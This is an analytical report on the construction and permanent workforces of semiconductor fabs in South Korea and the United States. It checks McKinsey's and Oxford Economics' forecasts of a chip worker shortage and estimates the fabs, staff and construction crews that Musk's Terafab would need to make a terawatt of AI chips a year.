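South Korea's two big memory companies are building much faster. Samsung's campus at Pyeongtaek and SK hynix's at Yongin are both in Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. Samsung planned to have six production buildings at Pyeongtaek, P1 to P6, by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries Wins 160 Billion KRW Contract*. The first three are in operation. P5 is due for completion in 2028 and will have six cleanrooms, two on each of its three floors, compared with four in P4.

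In February 2026 an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 people a day were working on P5, The Asia Business Daily reported. That estimate may include people working on P4, which is next door and was also unfinished. P5's builder, Samsung C&T, is having racks of gas pipes and electrical lines made off site, so the project employs more people than the site figure shows.

The crew could still grow a lot. In June, when P5's exterior was under construction, a local real estate agent told Financial News (2026) that interior work was rumored to bring another 20,000 to 30,000 workers. This is hearsay, but a peak well above 20,000 is plausible because much of the labor of building a fab goes into fitting it out.

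SK hynix plans four fabs at Yongin. The first will have six cleanrooms across two main structures. The company has been building the first half of that fab, presumably three cleanrooms, since February 2025. Before work began, the city expected about 10,000 construction workers a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A TF Team to Support Semiconductor Production Fab at 'Yongin SK Hynix'*.

| Project | Cleanrooms | Construction workers a day | Workers per cleanroom |
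|---|---|---|---|
| Clay, one fab at its peak (Micron's estimate) | 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Yongin, first half of Fab 1 (the city's forecast) | 3 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| Pyeongtaek P5 in February 2026 (press estimate) | 6 | 15,000 to 20,000 | 2,500 to 3,300 |

The table counts each Clay fab as a single cleanroom, and cleanrooms differ in size, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, its figures are fairly similar to one another and close to the 3,000 to 5,000 workers per fab in Arizona. The Korean crews are larger mostly because each is building several modules at once. If P5's crew did grow by 20,000 to 30,000, it would have 5,800 to 8,300 workers per cleanroom, high even by American standards.

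The city of Yongin expected the first phase to take 3 million person-days of labor over two years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Yongin First Production Line Building Permit Granted*. At 250 working days a year, that is 12,000 job-years, or an average of 6,000 people on site, so the forecast of 10,000 a day is probably a peak.

Exyte's figure for one very large fab was 15,000 to 20,000 job-years, so three cleanrooms for 12,000 would be very little labor. The city may have counted only the construction of the building and its main systems, not the work of connecting the production machines. It also made the estimate in advance, while promoting the project's benefits to local businesses. Some of the difference could be real, though, because Korean contractors build fabs almost continuously and their workers have more practice.

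SK hynix broke ground on its first Yongin fab on February 24, 2025, aiming to complete the first phase in May 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. It later moved the opening of the first cleanroom forward from May to February 2027, according to the same newspaper's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In*. That would be 24 months after groundbreaking, a little longer than Exyte's figure for Taiwan and about half the time Micron now allows for its first fab in Clay.

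### Where the Korean workers came from

The 10,000 workers expected at Yongin outnumber the residents of Wonsam, the township where the site is. The city set up a task force to deal with traffic, parking and lodging, which suggests it expected most of them to come from elsewhere. SK hynix also promised to use 450 billion won's worth of local resources, but that could mean renting equipment rather than hiring people.

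Pyeongtaek's population grew from about 460,000 in 2015, when the Samsung project started, to 578,000 in 2022, mainly because people moved in, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Butterfly Effect of Samsung Electronics Pyeongtaek Campus*. Many of the newcomers must have been Samsung employees, suppliers' staff and their families rather than builders, and construction workers who rented a room for a few months may not have registered as residents.

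Pyeongtaek had 578,000 people, fewer than the five counties around Clay, yet its crew is about four times as large as Micron's planned peak. A subway line and high-speed trains connect it to Seoul, so its contractors can recruit from one of the largest labor markets in the world. The number of skilled workers who can reach a site matters more than the number who live near it, and by that measure, building four fabs at once would be much harder in Clay.

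Contractors at Pyeongtaek also had to rebuild their crew after a pause. Samsung began P4 in 2022 and P5 later, then stopped work on both when the memory market slumped, according to SamMobile (2025). The cranes at P5 started moving again in November 2025, and by early February the site had its 15,000 to 20,000 workers. Unless many of them were already working on P4, the contractors took about three months to assemble a crew larger than TSMC's in Arizona.

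Nobody can train a pipefitter in three months, so the skilled workers must have learned their trades before the restart. Some may have built earlier phases of the same campus and worked on other construction sites during the pause. The restart shows how fast a country with experienced fab builders can move them to one project, but it is little evidence of how fast the country could train more. A company that pauses construction also risks losing its workers to a competitor before it needs them again.

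That risk is growing in South Korea. SK hynix planned to start the second half of its first Yongin fab in August 2026 and has settled its plans for the second fab, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*. Samsung has room for six fabs at its own Yongin complex and has moved the first one's opening up by one or two years, to 2029, as Financial News' *Samsung says first fab at Yongin semiconductor plant to begin operations* (2026) reports. P5 and SK hynix's first phase together already need 25,000 to 30,000 workers if both crews are at their estimated size. Samsung will probably have to start building its Yongin fab before it finishes P5, so it couldn't move the whole crew from one to the other.

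Building many fabs in one region also exposes them to the same disruptions. On June 8, 2026, the union of ready-mixed concrete drivers went on strike over delivery fees, and pouring stopped at both Pyeongtaek and Yongin, according to Borecraft's *Concrete strike halts pouring at Samsung and SK Hynix fab sites*. More than 90 percent of the drivers in the two areas belonged to the union, so the chipmakers had few others to call on.

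## US forecasts of a shortage of chip workers to 2030

US industry groups have warned for years that chipmakers will have too few engineers and technicians to run their fabs. The latest forecast is a shortage of up to 157,000 people by 2030. These forecasts cover only the permanent staff of chipmakers and some of their suppliers. They exclude the pipefitters and electricians who build fabs, whom data-center builders also want to hire.

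### How McKinsey calculated the gap

McKinsey published the latest forecast in July 2026 with the SEMI Foundation, the training arm of the industry association SEMI, and with the National Network for Microelectronics Education, a federally funded body that the foundation runs. TechEd Magazine gives the title as *Closing the Talent Gap in the Semiconductor Industry*.

McKinsey estimated that the industry will need about 189,000 additional full-time workers between 2026 and 2030, according to Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. Of these, 104,000 would be engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. It expected a supply of about 62,000, which gives the lower end of the range:

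*189,000 needed − 62,000 available = 127,000 short*

The upper end is 30,000 higher. McKinsey also expected training programs funded by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes US chipmaking, to add about 31,000 workers, so the upper figure is probably the gap if those programs add nobody. McKinsey built its previous range this way, according to its *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*. The lower figure in that forecast was the gap if the programs met all their targets.

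The demand estimate rests on more than $390 billion of announced investment, and most of the hiring comes after 2027, when several fabs are due to start up at once. The supply estimate is easier to follow in McKinsey's earlier forecast, *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024). McKinsey assumed that engineering and technician graduates would increase by 2 percent a year, that 52 percent of engineering graduates would take engineering jobs, and that 3 percent of those who did would join the chip industry. That came to about 1,500 engineers a year, and McKinsey added about 1,000 technicians.

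These percentages stay the same however many people chipmakers try to hire. If 1,500 engineers are 3 percent of the total, about 50,000 graduates enter engineering jobs each year. To fill 104,000 engineering jobs in five years with new graduates alone, chipmakers would have to hire around 40 percent of these graduates each year. That will not happen, so McKinsey is surely right that new graduates cannot meet demand on that scale. But chipmakers can also recruit experienced engineers from other industries.

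McKinsey seems to have estimated a larger supply of workers in 2026 than in 2024. Without the CHIPS-funded programs, its 2026 estimate comes to about 32,000 workers over five years, or more than 6,000 a year, compared with 2,500 a year in its 2024 estimate. It must have counted more sources of workers or raised its estimates for those it had already counted.

In March 2026, SEMI (2026) was still citing the 2024 forecast of a gap of 59,000 to 146,000 workers by 2029, but by late May it was using the new range. The upper end had barely changed, while the lower end had more than doubled, mainly because McKinsey now expected less from the training programs. In 2024 McKinsey thought the programs could reduce the gap by up to 87,000, eliminating the shortage of technicians and leaving a gap of 59,000 engineers. By 2026 it expected them to reduce the gap by only about 30,000.

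### Comparing the demand with real fabs

The headcounts from Arizona and New York can be used to check the 189,000. TSMC planned 6,000 direct jobs for its first $65 billion of investment in Arizona, and Micron plans 9,000 for a little over $100 billion in Clay, so both come to about 90 jobs per billion dollars. At that rate, $390 billion would create about 35,000 jobs at chipmakers. McKinsey attributed 74 percent of the demand to manufacturing, which is about 140,000 jobs, four times as many.

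Some of the difference must come from what McKinsey counted. The $390 billion includes packaging plants and materials factories, which may employ more people per dollar than a leading-edge fab. Fabs that make older kinds of chips with cheaper machines may also do so. A factor of four is still hard to explain this way, so McKinsey may also have assumed more staff per fab than the companies plan to employ.

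The figures for Arizona also look small beside the national total. McKinsey projected that the state will be short of 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians through 2030, which is 6 to 8 percent of the national gap, although Arizona has some of the largest projects in the country. Some of TSMC's later fabs will open after 2030, and Arizona's training programs have already met part of the demand for technicians, but other states would still have to account for more than 90 percent of the shortage.

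### The 2023 forecast

The older forecast, of a shortage of 67,000 workers, comes from *Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents almost the entire US chip industry, and Oxford Economics, the consultancy it commissioned to make the forecast. Oxford Economics estimated that the industry employed 345,000 people at the start of 2023, of whom 206,000 made chips, 30,000 made chipmaking machines and 109,000 worked in design. It expected the total to reach about 460,000 by 2030. Of the 115,000 new jobs, 84,600 would be technical.

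To estimate the gap, Oxford first looked at the whole US economy. It counted the people completing relevant degrees and courses, subtracted foreign students who would leave the country and graduates who would work in other fields, and compared the result with projected job openings. Supply fell 20 percent short for technicians and 39 percent short for engineers and computer scientists.

Oxford then seems to have applied those percentages to openings in the chip industry. The openings in the table are from the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

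| Occupation | Chip industry openings to 2030 | Economy-wide gap | Openings × gap | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 134,300 | 20% | 26,900 | 26,400 |
| Engineers | 69,000 | 39% | 26,900 | 27,300 |
| Computer scientists | 34,500 | 39% | 13,500 | 13,400 |
| Total | 237,800 | | 67,300 | 67,100 |

The last two columns differ by no more than rounding the percentages would explain, so the 67,000 is an economy-wide shortage scaled down to the size of the chip industry. Oxford assumed that chipmakers would fill their vacancies no better or worse than other employers, although an industry that badly needed engineers could outbid the others.

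The gap is 28 percent of all openings, which include jobs that fall vacant when people retire or leave. The association often describes it as 58 percent of new jobs, which makes it sound as if chipmakers would fail to fill most of their vacancies.

Oxford's percentages also help to explain why the 2026 gap is so much larger. Applying them to McKinsey's demand gives a gap of about 60,000 (20 percent of 73,000 technicians plus 39 percent of 116,000 engineers and computer scientists). McKinsey's demand probably leaves out replacements for people who retire or leave, and adding them would raise the gap to nearly 90,000, still well below 127,000. So most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from their assumptions about supply. Oxford assumed that chipmakers would fill vacancies at the same rate as other employers, while McKinsey held the share of engineers who join the industry fixed.

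The rest reflects higher demand. Oxford expected 84,600 new technical jobs in about eight years, and McKinsey expected 189,000 in five. Companies announced many more projects between the two forecasts, and McKinsey included packaging and materials, which Oxford left out.

Both numbers remain in use. The association repeated the 67,000 figure in its 2026 industry report without recalculating it, according to *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

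### How long new engineers take to train

Karsten and Koslosky published their study in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They reviewed earlier forecasts, held a discussion with industry representatives in May 2025 and analyzed 3,441 US job postings. They cite forecasts of 70,000 to 120,000 added jobs by 2030 or 2032, all far below McKinsey's 189,000. US chip manufacturing did have a small shortage of workers in 2022. The study cites an estimate of about 13,000, including 7,000 in engineering, where 5 percent of positions were vacant.

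For a rapid expansion, the most useful figure in these forecasts is the one to two years it takes to train engineers new to the industry. A fab that needs experienced process engineers in 2028 therefore has to hire newcomers in 2026 or 2027, before it has any chips to sell.

The lag also burdens existing engineers, who have to train the new ones. If all 104,000 engineers in McKinsey's forecast came from outside the industry, at about 21,000 a year, between 21,000 and 42,000 would be in training at any time. US chip factories employ roughly 80,000 scientists and engineers (39 percent of 206,000), or two to four experienced people for every trainee. That is probably manageable, although the experienced engineers would have less time for their own work. If the industry grew much faster, trainees would soon outnumber the people able to teach them.

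The industry representatives at the discussion worried less about technicians than about engineers with advanced degrees. Colleges can train more technicians fairly quickly, but the shortage of these engineers depends more on immigration law than on training time. Six in ten people who earned advanced degrees in chip-related fields in 2024 were international students, and many of them cannot easily stay in the United States. Oxford estimated that about 16,000 foreign engineers with such degrees leave each year, and that the chip industry will be short a total of about 17,000 engineers with advanced degrees by 2030. Keeping about one in seven of those who leave would close that part of the gap, provided that they went to work for chipmakers.

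In 1999, industry advocates told Congress there was a shortage of engineers and asked it to admit more skilled immigrants. Karsten and Koslosky take this as a sign that the shortage is an old problem. It could equally mean that chipmakers have always wanted more engineers than they could hire at the wages they were willing to pay.

### Employment since 2023

In 2024, McKinsey forecast that demand would grow by 16,000 engineers and technicians that year and by another 31,000 in 2025. Instead, US employment in semiconductor and electronic component manufacturing fell 8 percent, from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. The staffing firm AMTEC cites these Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll figures in *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026).

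The official category includes other electronic components, such as circuit boards, so some of the lost jobs were unrelated to chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's count, which includes chip designers but leaves out most of those other components, hardly changed, from 345,000 in 2023 to about 342,000 in its 2026 report. Neither count shows the 47,000 extra jobs.

A shortage can keep employment flat because companies cannot hire the people they want, but it does not explain Intel's layoffs in this period. More than 900 people completed the ten-day technician course in Arizona, but according to Karsten and Koslosky, a sizable share of those surveyed were still looking for a job as employers slowed their hiring. The industry has long hired in booms and cut staff in slumps, which makes experienced people harder to keep.

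Late openings explain part of the error. Micron's first fab in Clay has slipped from 2028 to 2030, and Intel has delayed its Ohio site. A forecast that uses companies' announced dates without adjustment will show demand arriving too early, even if every fab is eventually built. This applies to the 2026 forecast too, since it depends on many fabs starting up between 2027 and 2030.

The subsidies may still have created jobs. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) estimated how many more people worked in the chip industry because of the law, using two comparisons of employment changes across US counties.

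| Comparison | Counties affected | Extra chip jobs per county | Increase | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with chip facilities and similar counties without them | 149 | 110 | 12.7% | 16,400 |
| Counties with fabs and counties with chip companies but no fabs | 83 | 180 | 11.8% | 14,900 |

Multiplying the number of counties by the jobs in each gives totals that match Erten and colleagues' national estimate of 15,000 to 16,000 jobs. They also give a rougher estimate of 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related industries. They found clear gains in local construction employment, but mixed evidence on whether total employment in the counties rose.

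National employment could still fall because this is a comparison with what would have happened without the law, when the industry would presumably have shrunk further. The second comparison would wrongly count jobs as new if chip companies had moved them from a county without fabs to one with them. The averages also hide large differences, since TSMC alone employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona.

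The results support the view that chip investment creates a modest number of permanent jobs, at least at first. The law set aside $52.7 billion and helped to attract hundreds of billions more from companies, yet it had added only about 16,000 jobs in the chip industry itself. Most of the new fabs had not opened, so the number should rise, but it would have to grow more than tenfold to reach McKinsey's 189,000.

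### Pay and retraining

All these forecasts treat the supply of workers as nearly independent of what chipmakers do. McKinsey's 3 percent is low largely because most engineering students choose better-paid work in software, according to Eastland and Smillie's *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*. Higher pay would change some of their minds, as it has for engineers in other industries, and chipmakers could afford it. Paying each of a fab's 2,000 employees $50,000 more a year would cost $100 million annually, or half a percent of the $20 billion it costs to build a very large fab. CHIPS-funded companies already offer higher wages than employers outside the industry, according to NIST's *Building US Semiconductor Workforce* (2025).

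Companies can also retrain people who have related skills. McKinsey calculated that Arizona could close its projected gap by retraining about 5 percent of the engineers and 2 percent of the technicians who work in jobs related to chipmaking. This implies that the state has about 118,000 such engineers and 210,000 such technicians.

Technicians do not need a related background. *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms* (Yu, 2026) describes a free three-month course at an Arizona community college that attracted a middle school teacher, a laid-off software developer and a business graduate. Courses and apprenticeships linked to employers place 70 to 90 percent of their trainees in jobs when companies are hiring.

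The organizations that publish these forecasts benefit from predicting a large shortage. The SEMI Foundation won an initial federal award of $40 million to run the education network, with up to $160 million more to follow, according to SEMI's *The National Network for Microelectronics Education* (2025). The 2026 analysis recommended that the government continue its funding, and SEMI's *National Network for Microelectronics Education Announces Inaugural Industry Advisory Committee* (2026) cites the gap as evidence that the network is urgently needed. Chipmakers also benefit, because a larger supply of trained engineers holds down wages. These interests give forecasters a reason to choose pessimistic assumptions, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

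The industry can reasonably reply that most of the demand is due after 2027, so layoffs in 2024 are weak evidence about it, and that a company that waits until its fab opens to train engineers will be too late. In McKinsey's survey, 73 percent of chip employers already reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48 percent for technicians. AMTEC argues that the country lacks particular skills rather than workers in general, and that higher pay alone will not supply them. McKinsey partner Taylor Roundtree told Eastland and Smillie that the United States had gone decades without a significant buildout, so teachers and career advisers seldom suggest the industry to students.

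This argument is persuasive for experienced process engineers, because no course can produce them in a few months, but it is much weaker for technicians. Employers' complaints about hiring are also hard to interpret, since a company may struggle to hire engineers simply because it pays less than a software firm.

The forecast supply of 62,000 more workers in five years would expand an industry of 342,000 by about 3.4 percent a year. The country might manage roughly that if chipmakers changed little about pay or recruitment, so it is closer to a minimum than a limit. Meeting all the demand McKinsey forecasts would take growth of about 9 percent a year. Doubling capacity every three years with the same staff per fab would take 26 percent, and chipmakers could not come close to that without recruiting heavily from other industries.

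## Terafab: the workforce for one terawatt of AI chips a year

Elon Musk's Terafab could need more people, if it ever reached full size, than the 189,000 extra workers in McKinsey's forecast for the whole US chip industry. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants to make enough AI chips each year to draw one terawatt (a trillion watts) of electricity. Because the target is fixed, we can estimate how many wafers, fabs and workers it would take.

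### The plan and its status

Musk announced Terafab in Austin, Texas, on March 21, 2026, as a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, which SpaceX had bought the month before. The plant would start at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026). It would make processors and memory and package them together. About 80 percent of the output would go into satellites that serve as data centers in orbit. Musk also promised that millions of Tesla's humanoid robots would help build and run the plant, but the estimates below assume that people do all the work.

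Musk said he would begin with a smaller "advanced technology fab" in Austin and gave no date for the large one, Carlson and Grush reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (2026). Intel joined a few weeks later. SpaceX's filing for its stock listing mentions only a "general framework" with Tesla and Intel and leaves later stages to separate agreements, according to a news report in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026). The first phase will probably use Intel's 14A process, according to *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* from Tom's Hardware.

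The project now has two sites, a research fab at Tesla's factory near Austin and a production complex planned for Grimes County, a rural area about 70 miles from Houston. The companies have not explained how work will move from one to the other, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*. In August the state put the first phase in Grimes County at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs for engineers, technicians and operators (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The finished complex would have 100 million square feet of floor space. The world's largest building has about 19 million (Fortune, 2026).

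By late September, crews had poured concrete foundations at a Terafab site in Texas and were clearing more land, according to Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026). On October 20, Musk told investors that the project aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, a schedule he called "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). If work on the production fab began in summer 2026, the schedule allows a little over two years, compared with about three and a half for TSMC's first fab in Arizona. Builders in Taiwan and South Korea, who have had far more practice, do work that fast.

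### The first fab and the terawatt goal

SpaceX's commitments in Grimes County are tiny compared with what making a terawatt of chips a year would take. The company has signed eight agreements that lower its school taxes, covering four phases of construction in each of two school districts. The investments in the Texas Comptroller's *Current Agreements* total about $120 billion, with $16 billion for the first phase, $39 billion each for the second and third, and $26 billion for the fourth. SpaceX plans to build the second phase from 2029 to 2031, according to the Texas Comptroller, and expects to finish the fourth in 2036. After each phase, it will decide whether to build the next.

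A leading-edge fab costs roughly $30 billion, so $120 billion would pay for about four by 2036. The number could be lower, since some of the money will go to memory, packaging and a power supply. The first phase costs just over half as much as one normal fab. In its *Project Description* for the state, SpaceX wrote that the site could expand far beyond these phases, but it gave no dates or amounts.

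The planned floor space suggests a much larger ambition. Micron's fabs in Clay will each have 600,000 square feet of cleanroom. If a quarter of Terafab's 100 million square feet were cleanroom, as in a building that uses one level out of four for production, it could hold about 40 such fabs. That is ten times as many as $120 billion would buy, but still far fewer than a terawatt would take.

In March, Musk's companies described the terawatt as the plant's eventual output, but the project's website now describes it as the combined demand of SpaceX and Tesla, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). Neither company has set a date for reaching a terawatt.

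The 3,000 jobs the state announced are permanent positions for Phase 1 alone, KXXV reported. The tax agreements require only ten jobs each, or 80 in total, and the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Frequently Asked Questions* states that construction jobs do not count toward this requirement. Tom Johnson, who runs a local development agency, said in the City of College Station's *The real numbers behind Terafab's job promises* that the numbers confused people because they depend on the phase and the type of job.

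Terafab's first phase would employ 3,000 people on an investment of $16.8 billion. That is about 180 per billion dollars, twice the rate at TSMC's and Micron's new sites. The higher rate is reasonable because TSMC also had about 3,000 people at its first Arizona fab, and because Terafab plans to design chips, make the masks that carry their patterns, and package them on the same site. If the later phases needed only 90 people per billion dollars, all four phases together would employ about 12,000.

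### From a terawatt to wafers

The research firm Bernstein estimated how many fabs a terawatt of AI chips a year would need, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* describes its method. Bernstein first divided the terawatt by the power of one rack of AI servers, which it put at 120 to 600 kilowatts. This gives 1.7 to 8.3 million racks a year. It then estimated how many processors and memory chips the racks would contain, based on designs by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors. From the size of each chip and the yield (the share of chips that work), it calculated how many wafers the chips would require.

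Bernstein estimated that Terafab would need 22.4 million wafers a year for GPUs, the processors that do most of the AI calculations, and 2.7 million for the CPUs that work alongside them. It would need another 15.8 million for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit next to the GPUs. Assuming that a fab begins processing 50,000 wafers a month, Bernstein concluded that Terafab would need 142 to 358 fabs.

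Bernstein's wafer totals are inconsistent with its range of fabs. The three totals add up to 40.9 million wafers a year, which would take about 68 fabs that each start 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. A range of 142 to 358 fabs implies 85 million to 215 million wafers a year. Bernstein may have calculated the range for several generations of Nvidia hardware and the wafer totals for only one, but Tom's Hardware does not explain the difference. The wafer totals are the better starting point because anyone can check the calculations that follow from them.

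Musk's own target of a million wafers a month comes to 12 million a year, less than a third of Bernstein's total. Even if Terafab bought its memory elsewhere and used all 12 million wafers for processors, it would make only about half of the 25.1 million processor wafers in Bernstein's estimate.

Musk could still be right, because his target measures the electricity that chips use rather than the calculations they perform. Bernstein estimates that the hardware made from each GPU wafer draws about 45 kilowatts. If Terafab's chips drew twice as much power per wafer, it could reach a terawatt with half as many wafers. It does plan a high-power chip for use in space. Musk may also have chosen the wafer and terawatt targets separately, without anyone checking whether they matched.

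### From wafers to fabs

Tom's Hardware objected that 50,000 wafers a month is too many for a leading-edge processor fab and too few for a memory fab. It made its own estimate from Bernstein's wafer totals, assuming 20,000 wafers a month for each processor fab and 150,000 for each memory fab. Its processor fab is a single module, which matches the definition of a fab used for Arizona and New York.

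| Step | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 25.1 million | 15.8 million |
| Wafers a year per fab | 240,000 | 1.8 million |
| Fabs with no losses | 105 | 9 |
| Assumed yield | 80% | 70% |
| Fabs after losses | 131 | 13 |

The last row corrects the published figures, which were 126 processor fabs and at least 12 memory fabs. At a yield of 80 percent, a fifth of the output is lost, so the number of fabs has to be divided by 0.8:

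*105 ÷ 0.8 = 131*

Tom's Hardware seems to have multiplied by 1.2 instead. The correction raises the total from 138 to 144.

The true number of fabs could easily be lower than 144. Bernstein had already assumed a yield when it calculated the number of wafers, so dividing by 0.8 and 0.7 may count the same losses twice, in which case 114 fabs would be enough. But a new chipmaker will probably have worse yields than Nvidia's suppliers for several years, and no fab runs without interruptions, so 144 seems a reasonable estimate, if slightly high.

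TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million full-sized wafers in 2025, many of them made with older processes. Terafab's processor fabs would start about 31 million a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC has 35 to 50 modules for full-sized wafers, built over several decades, and that the three big memory companies together have about three dozen.

### Permanent staff

At 1,500 to 3,000 workers per fab, 144 fabs would need 216,000 to 432,000 people. The figure of 1,500 is the number each additional fab would need under the formula that fitted TSMC's plans for Arizona, and 3,000 is the staff of TSMC's first fab there. TSMC's plan for three fabs and Micron's for four suggest that an ordinary fab on a large site would need 2,000 to 2,250 workers. At 2,000 per fab, Terafab would need 288,000.

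Tom's Hardware estimated over 300,000 workers by assuming more than 150 fabs with 1,500 employees each, but 150 × 1,500 is only 225,000. Its total would require at least 2,000 people per fab. TSMC and Micron plan for that many, so the total may be about right despite the arithmetic error.

TSMC's total workforce provides another check. The company had 83,825 full-time employees at the end of 2024, or about 1,700 to 2,400 for each of its 35 to 50 modules. That includes researchers, head-office staff and people who work in packaging or in fabs for smaller wafers, so the number who run each module must be lower, but Terafab would need researchers and managers too. At TSMC's ratio, 144 fabs would have 241,000 to 345,000 employees, which supports an estimate of about 300,000.

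The largest uncertainty is how many people the memory fabs need. A plant that starts 150,000 wafers a month is several times the size of a normal processor fab, so 1,500 to 3,000 people may be far too few. With 2,000, it would have only 13 employees per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, while most cases in Arizona fell between 65 and 150. Memory takes fewer processing steps, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. If each memory plant consisted of three modules, the total would rise to 170 fabs and 340,000 people.

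| Case | Fabs | Staff per fab | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low staffing | 144 | 1,500 | 216,000 |
| Staffing planned by TSMC and Micron | 144 | 2,000 | 288,000 |
| High staffing | 144 | 3,000 | 432,000 |
| Bernstein's wafer totals already include yield losses | 114 | 2,000 | 228,000 |
| Processor fabs twice as large (40,000 wafers a month) | 79 | 3,000 | 237,000 |
| Each memory plant counts as three fabs | 170 | 2,000 | 340,000 |
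| Bernstein's own range (50,000 wafers a month) | 142 to 358 | 3,750 | 530,000 to 1.3 million |

Building larger fabs would reduce the number of fabs needed more than the number of workers. Intel's Fab 52 can start 40,000 wafers a month, twice as many as each fab in this estimate, but its promised staff is also about twice the low figure for staff per fab. The last row applies Fab 52's ratio of 75 people per 1,000 monthly wafer starts. Its totals deserve little weight because they are based on two to five times as many wafers as Bernstein's published totals, which makes them very high.

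A workforce of 288,000 would be three and a half times the size of TSMC's and would exceed the 206,000 people who made chips in the United States at the start of 2023. If engineers and scientists made up 39 percent of it, as they do in US chip factories today, Terafab would need about 112,000 of them. That is more than the 104,000 additional engineers McKinsey expects the entire US industry to need by 2030.

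Musk's companies also have no experienced fab staff to train new hires. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla hiring semiconductor fabs construction manager* reported that, early in the project, Tesla advertised for a manager to run the whole construction program, from first concept to production. Tesla also advertised in Taiwan for engineers with at least ten years' experience of advanced processes, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Ramps TeraFab Hiring in Taiwan* (2026). These engineers combine hundreds of production steps into one process and raise its yield. Taiwanese media saw the advertisements for engineers as an attempt to recruit from TSMC.

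That approach could work for a first fab, especially as Intel can now contribute its own people, but not for 144 fabs built at about the same time. TSMC sent 500 extra workers from Taiwan to finish its first Arizona fab, according to Tom's Hardware. If every Terafab module needed 500 experienced people from elsewhere, all 144 would need 72,000, or 86 percent of TSMC's workforce. Far fewer people would be enough if the fabs opened over ten or fifteen years, because the same team could start up one fab after another and train its successors.

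Local recruitment should be easier. SpaceX says 60 to 80 percent of new hires at its other Texas sites were local residents, and it expects a similar share at Terafab. Grimes County has only 29,268 residents, so most of these workers will have to come from neighboring Brazos County, where College Station is, or from farther away. They could fill many technician jobs after a few months of training, but few will have worked in a leading-edge fab.

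### Construction workers

Tom's Hardware puts the peak crew for one leading-edge fab at 4,000 to 7,000 people. If the crew grows and shrinks steadily, its average size is half its peak, so the midpoint of 5,500 gives an average of 2,750. Over three years, that comes to 8,250 job-years per fab.

The records from other sites suggest that this is too low.

| Basis | Job-years per fab |
|---|---|
| 5,500 workers at the peak, three years | 8,250 |
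| Micron's plan for Clay: 4,200 at the peak, about four years | 8,400 to 10,000 |
| TSMC in Arizona: 3,000 to 5,000 per fab, about three and a half years | 10,500 to 17,500 |
| Exyte's very large fab | 15,000 to 20,000 |

The Clay figure omits workers who assemble parts of the building elsewhere. The Arizona figure depends on the crew of late 2026 being typical of the whole construction period, which it may not be. Exyte's figure could be the best match, because its very large fab is close in cost and equipment to the modern processor fab that Tom's Hardware describes. But the city of Yongin forecast only 12,000 job-years for three cleanrooms, and a contractor that built more than a hundred similar fabs would surely learn to use less labor. A range of 8,250 to 15,000 covers most of these possibilities.

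At 8,250 job-years each, 144 fabs take about 1.19 million job-years, or 238,000 workers if the work is spread evenly over five years. At 15,000 job-years each, they take 2.16 million job-years, or 432,000 workers over the same period.

The work could not really be spread so evenly. If each fab takes three years and the last must be finished by the end of the fifth, every fab has to be started in the first two years. All 144 would then be under construction during the third year:

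*144 fabs × 2,750 workers = 396,000 workers*

This is two-thirds more than the five-year average, and it would be higher if the fabs' peaks coincided. A longer schedule reduces the workforce in the busiest year by more than it reduces the average.

| Years to finish all 144 | Fabs started each year | Average workforce | Busiest year, at 8,250 job-years per fab | Busiest year, at 15,000 job-years per fab |
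|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 for two years | 238,000 | 396,000 | 720,000 |
| 10 | About 21 for seven years | 119,000 | 170,000 | 309,000 |
| 15 | 12 for twelve years | 79,000 | 99,000 | 180,000 |

The average in the third column uses the lower labor estimate. For comparison, TSMC planned to start or continue work on eight wafer fabs in 2025, so even the fifteen-year schedule is probably faster than any one company has ever built fabs. The five-year schedule would require nine times TSMC's pace.

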